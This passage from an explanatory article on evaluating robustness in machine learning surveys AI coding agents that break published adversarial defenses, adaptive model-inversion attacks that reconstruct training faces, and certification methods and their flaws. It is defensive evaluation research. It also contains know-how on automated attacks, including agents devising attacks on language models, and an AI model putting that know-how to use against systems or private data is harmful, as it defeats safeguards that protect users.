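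The agent failed on 20 defenses before it had to work out an attack. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. But the later failures involved exactly the skill that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. When following the gradient didn't lead to adversarial examples, the model never found the right fix. In one case it had replaced a component's gradient with the gradient of the sum of the pixel values, which is nonzero but useless.

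It broke 11 of the real defenses (21%) and 13 of the course's 24. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the course's defenses but only about 13% of the real ones, so success on tidy exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

Results improved within months. In the July 2025 version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, while a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course's defenses. Those models are now several generations old, so current agents can probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents have since devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods.

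These scores may be too high because some of the defenses have published breaks that a model may have seen in training, although giving the model the attack paper didn't help it much. A score of 100% may also be impossible, because a defense with real robustness can keep more than half of its clean accuracy under any attack. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps 79% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

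The 2020 claim holds if it means that no fixed attack suits every defense, but it is too strong if it means that no program can adapt an attack, since programs now do so for a substantial minority of real defenses. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so designers have little excuse not to run an agent before they publish. A successful attack is easy to verify automatically, but an agent's failure to break a defense is much weaker evidence about the defense, because many attempts fail because of problems with old code.

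### Fixed attacks on private training data

Privacy researchers have made the same mistake with model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained classifier to reconstruct recognizable images of its training classes, such as particular people's faces. The usual measure is the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier assigns to the right person. A weak attack recovers fewer faces, so the defense looks more effective than it is.

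Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested nine defenses, three models trained in other ways and one undefended model. Earlier evaluations had mostly run a standard attack with its published settings, even against defenses that alter the gradients it follows. Smith and colleagues kept the same target models and image generator but replaced the attack's loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. On FaceScrub, a dataset of face photographs, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

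Leakage increased most for NegLS, a defense that suppresses the attack's gradients. The standard attack recovered the right identity in 10.5% of reconstructions, and the modified attack did so in 69.2%. The undefended model's leakage also rose, from 82.3% to 96.9%, so most of NegLS's apparent advantage came from the weakness of the standard attack, though some of it remains, at least against these attacks.

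The independent classifier used to evaluate the reconstructions can also be wrong. For one adversarially trained model, the standard classifier recognized 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognized 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as correct, so the size of the leak remains uncertain even when the attack works.

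These attacks are only partly adaptive by Tramèr and colleagues' standard. Smith and colleagues applied the same two modified attacks to every model and took the strongest result, instead of designing an attack for each defense, so the true leakage could be even higher.

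## What can a proof of robustness add?

Certificates, or proofs of robustness, give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas even a careful adaptive evaluation gives only an upper bound. A certification method computes limits on the classifier's output that hold for every allowed input, including inputs that an attack would never reach. Gradient masking can't inflate a valid certificate, because the proof doesn't depend on a search for adversarial examples. If the method is weak, the limits are too wide and the proof fails, so certified accuracy comes out too low.

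Zhang and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of the defense in Ensemble everything everywhere to roughly 11% on CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy on the same images could never have exceeded that figure, even if nobody had found the attack.

### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in a network with an interval that must contain it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rules. If a layer computes $Wz+b$ and its inputs lie in intervals with centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs lie in intervals with

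$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, the unit that outputs zero or its input, whichever is larger, never decreases as its input grows. The method therefore applies it to the two ends of the interval separately.

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs,

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-0.9),\quad s=h_1-h_2+0.2,$$

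that labels an input correctly while $s$ is positive. The input $(0.6,\,0.4)$ gives $h_1=0.2$, $h_2=0.1$ and a score of 0.3.

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, $h_1$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least $0.1-0.2+0.2=0.1$, which proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

With a budget of 0.1, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.4. The input to the second ReLU lies between $-0.1$ and 0.3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.3. The lower bound on the score is now $0-0.3+0.2=-0.1$, so the proof fails. But the score can't fall that far, because $h_1=0$ requires the input $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $h_2=0.3$ requires $(0.7,\,0.5)$. Interval bounds don't account for this conflict because they are computed for each unit separately. The true minimum at this budget is 0.1. The label holds at every budget below 0.15, but interval bounds can prove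 this only below 0.075.

Interval bounds also work on the earlier linear classifier that rounds its inputs to tenths, because rounding is a nondecreasing function too. At a budget of 0.3, the lower bound on the classifier's score is $-0.3$, so the method correctly gives no certificate, even though FGSM and PGD found no adversarial example.

The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But in an ordinary deep network, the excess width grows from layer to layer until the bounds are useless. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks on the bounds themselves. Part of their loss uses the worst logits the intervals allow, with the true class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. They raised the budget gradually from zero, and training adjusted the networks so that the bounds became tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy rose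 from a previous best of 21.78% to 32.04%.

### Checking every case

Given enough time, a complete verifier determines whether an adversarial example exists. In the small network at a budget of 0.1, the input to the first ReLU never falls below zero, so only the second can switch between on and off. If the second is off, the score is $s=x_1-x_2+0.2$, which is at least 0.2. If it is on, the score is $s=1.1-2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, which proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Interval bounds couldn't prove this.

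Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can give more than a billion. Practical verifiers use branch and bound, which computes a bound for a whole group of cases and splits the group only if the bound is too loose to settle the whole group. This saves a lot of work on some networks, but not in the worst case.

Researchers therefore set time limits. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image, then tried a less precise method that needed less computation, and counted any image still undecided as not robust. At ten minutes each, 10,000 images could take 69 days on one machine.

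A complete verifier can also find adversarial examples that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 8 that a small network classified correctly even after 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts at a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network label the image as a 2.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier $g$ from any base classifier $f$. The new classifier returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is present in the image:

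$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

If the top class has a probability of at least $\underline p>0.5$, then $g$ returns the same label for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof shows that, among all base classifiers that give the top class this probability, a perturbation $\delta$ lowers that probability most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<R$. The bound therefore holds for every such $f$, whether or not $f$ has useful gradients.

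With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\underline p=0.99$, the radius is $0.25\times2.326\approx0.58$. A perturbation of length 0.3 could lower the probability from 99% to no less than 87%. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.58 guarantees robustness only to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to about 2.7/255.

Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower confidence bound on its probability. If the bound isn't above one half, the procedure abstains. They allow a 0.1% chance per image of certifying too large a radius.

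Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound at error rate $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$, even if the classifier would give the same label to every possible image. Certifying $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 copies with the same label, and certifying $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million.

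More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognize. Guaranteeing 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on CIFAR-10 through this conversion requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. With 100,000 copies, $\sigma$ must be at least 0.46, nearly half the range from black to full brightness, even if every copy gets the same label.

### Limiting how fast the scores change

A third approach is to build networks whose logits change only slowly as the input changes. A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If $L$ is known for $\ell_2$ distances, dividing the gap between the two highest logits by $L\sqrt2$ gives a certified $\ell_2$ radius. Calculating this radius requires only one run of the network.

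Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound on $L$, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore constrain every layer to a constant of 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. Training then has to enlarge the gaps between logits without using larger weights.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the gap alone is a poor measure of robustness. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's gap falls from 10.2 to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a gap of only 0.34 on the same image, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

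### Certified and empirical scores

Certified accuracy depends heavily on whether the network was trained to make its robustness easier to prove. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture. The teacher had only adversarial training, while the student learned to match the teacher's internal values and also trained on interval bounds. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The certificates come from branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

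| Network | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 2/255 | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| Student | 8/255 | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |

The teachers do better under AutoAttack, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about them. A certified accuracy of zero therefore doesn't show that a network lacks robustness.

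Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack need to be measured on the same images. De Palma's student model on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, has a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.30%. The lower bound seems to exceed the upper bound, but the certified figure covers only 500 images.

De Palma's student networks reach certified accuracies of 64.43% at 2/255 and 35.05% at 8/255 on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, averaged over six training runs. He calls his results a new state of the art for certified training of ReLU networks. The figure at 8/255 is only three points above what Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018, and De Palma acknowledges that Lipschitz methods do better at that budget.

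Bartoldson and colleagues' network has the best empirical score at 8/255, 73.71%, which is about 39 points above De Palma's certified figure. Little of this gap comes from loose proofs about De Palma's networks, because their accuracy under AutoAttack averages 36.40%, only 1.4 points above the certified figure. The other 37 points are the difference in empirical accuracy between two different kinds of network. They could reflect real robustness that current methods can't prove, adversarial examples that nobody has found, or both.

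Most of the gap between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy is probably robustness that hasn't been proved. Stronger attacks have hardly lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks, and De Palma says that verifiers fail on such networks because they can't finish in a reasonable time. But this judgment rests on past attacks, and the proofs don't show whether it is right. An evaluation that separates images into proved, broken and undecided shows how much is uncertain. For De Palma's teacher at 8/255, about 42% of all images are undecided.

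*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best deterministic results for $\ell_2$ perturbations. It scaled a 1-Lipschitz network to 512 million parameters on CIFAR-10. With synthetic training images, the network's clean accuracy is 92.7%, and its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). RobustBench's budget of 0.5 is slightly larger than the largest of these radii, so its scores aren't directly comparable. At 0.5, the network's certified accuracy can be at most 55.8%.

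On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% at that budget in 2019 with randomized smoothing, although they tested only 500 images and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The newer network's advantage is that its certificates are deterministic and take one run instead of 100,000.

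### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong classifier can have a valid certificate for its wrong answer. Researchers know the labels in a test set, so they can count only correct predictions toward certified accuracy. In use, a system can compute a certificate for a new image, but nobody has checked the label. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle images from a different camera or of unfamiliar objects.

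The guarantee covers only the stated norm and budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that if only the class probabilities under Gaussian noise are known, the set of perturbations that smoothing can certify is exactly an $\ell_2$ ball. A small rotation or elastic distortion can easily move an image outside it.

Programming errors can inflate certified accuracy even though gradient masking can't. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58, although nearly all of those images had adversarial examples within that distance.

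The power method is a common source of such errors because it estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. For example, an estimate of 1 for a true constant of 1.25 makes the radius 25% too large. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this. Evaluators should also attack certified images, because one success against a deterministic certificate proves that there is an error in the theorem, the code or the arithmetic.

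The theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. If rounding let each of 32 layers magnify distances by 1% more than assumed, the network's constant could be 1.37 instead of 1, and its certified radii up to 37% too large. Hu and colleagues train their network in a 16-bit format to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that its guarantee therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The effect may be small in practice. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) found that the GloRo library's own estimates closely matched sound calculations in real arithmetic for the models it tested, though this doesn't rule out models built to exploit rounding.

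Smoothing still requires a lot of computation. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. A prediction without a certificate can use fewer noisy copies, and 100 copies of an ImageNet image took 0.15 seconds. But with only 100 votes, the classifier abstained on 12% of unmodified images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions within the certified radius by choosing a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie.
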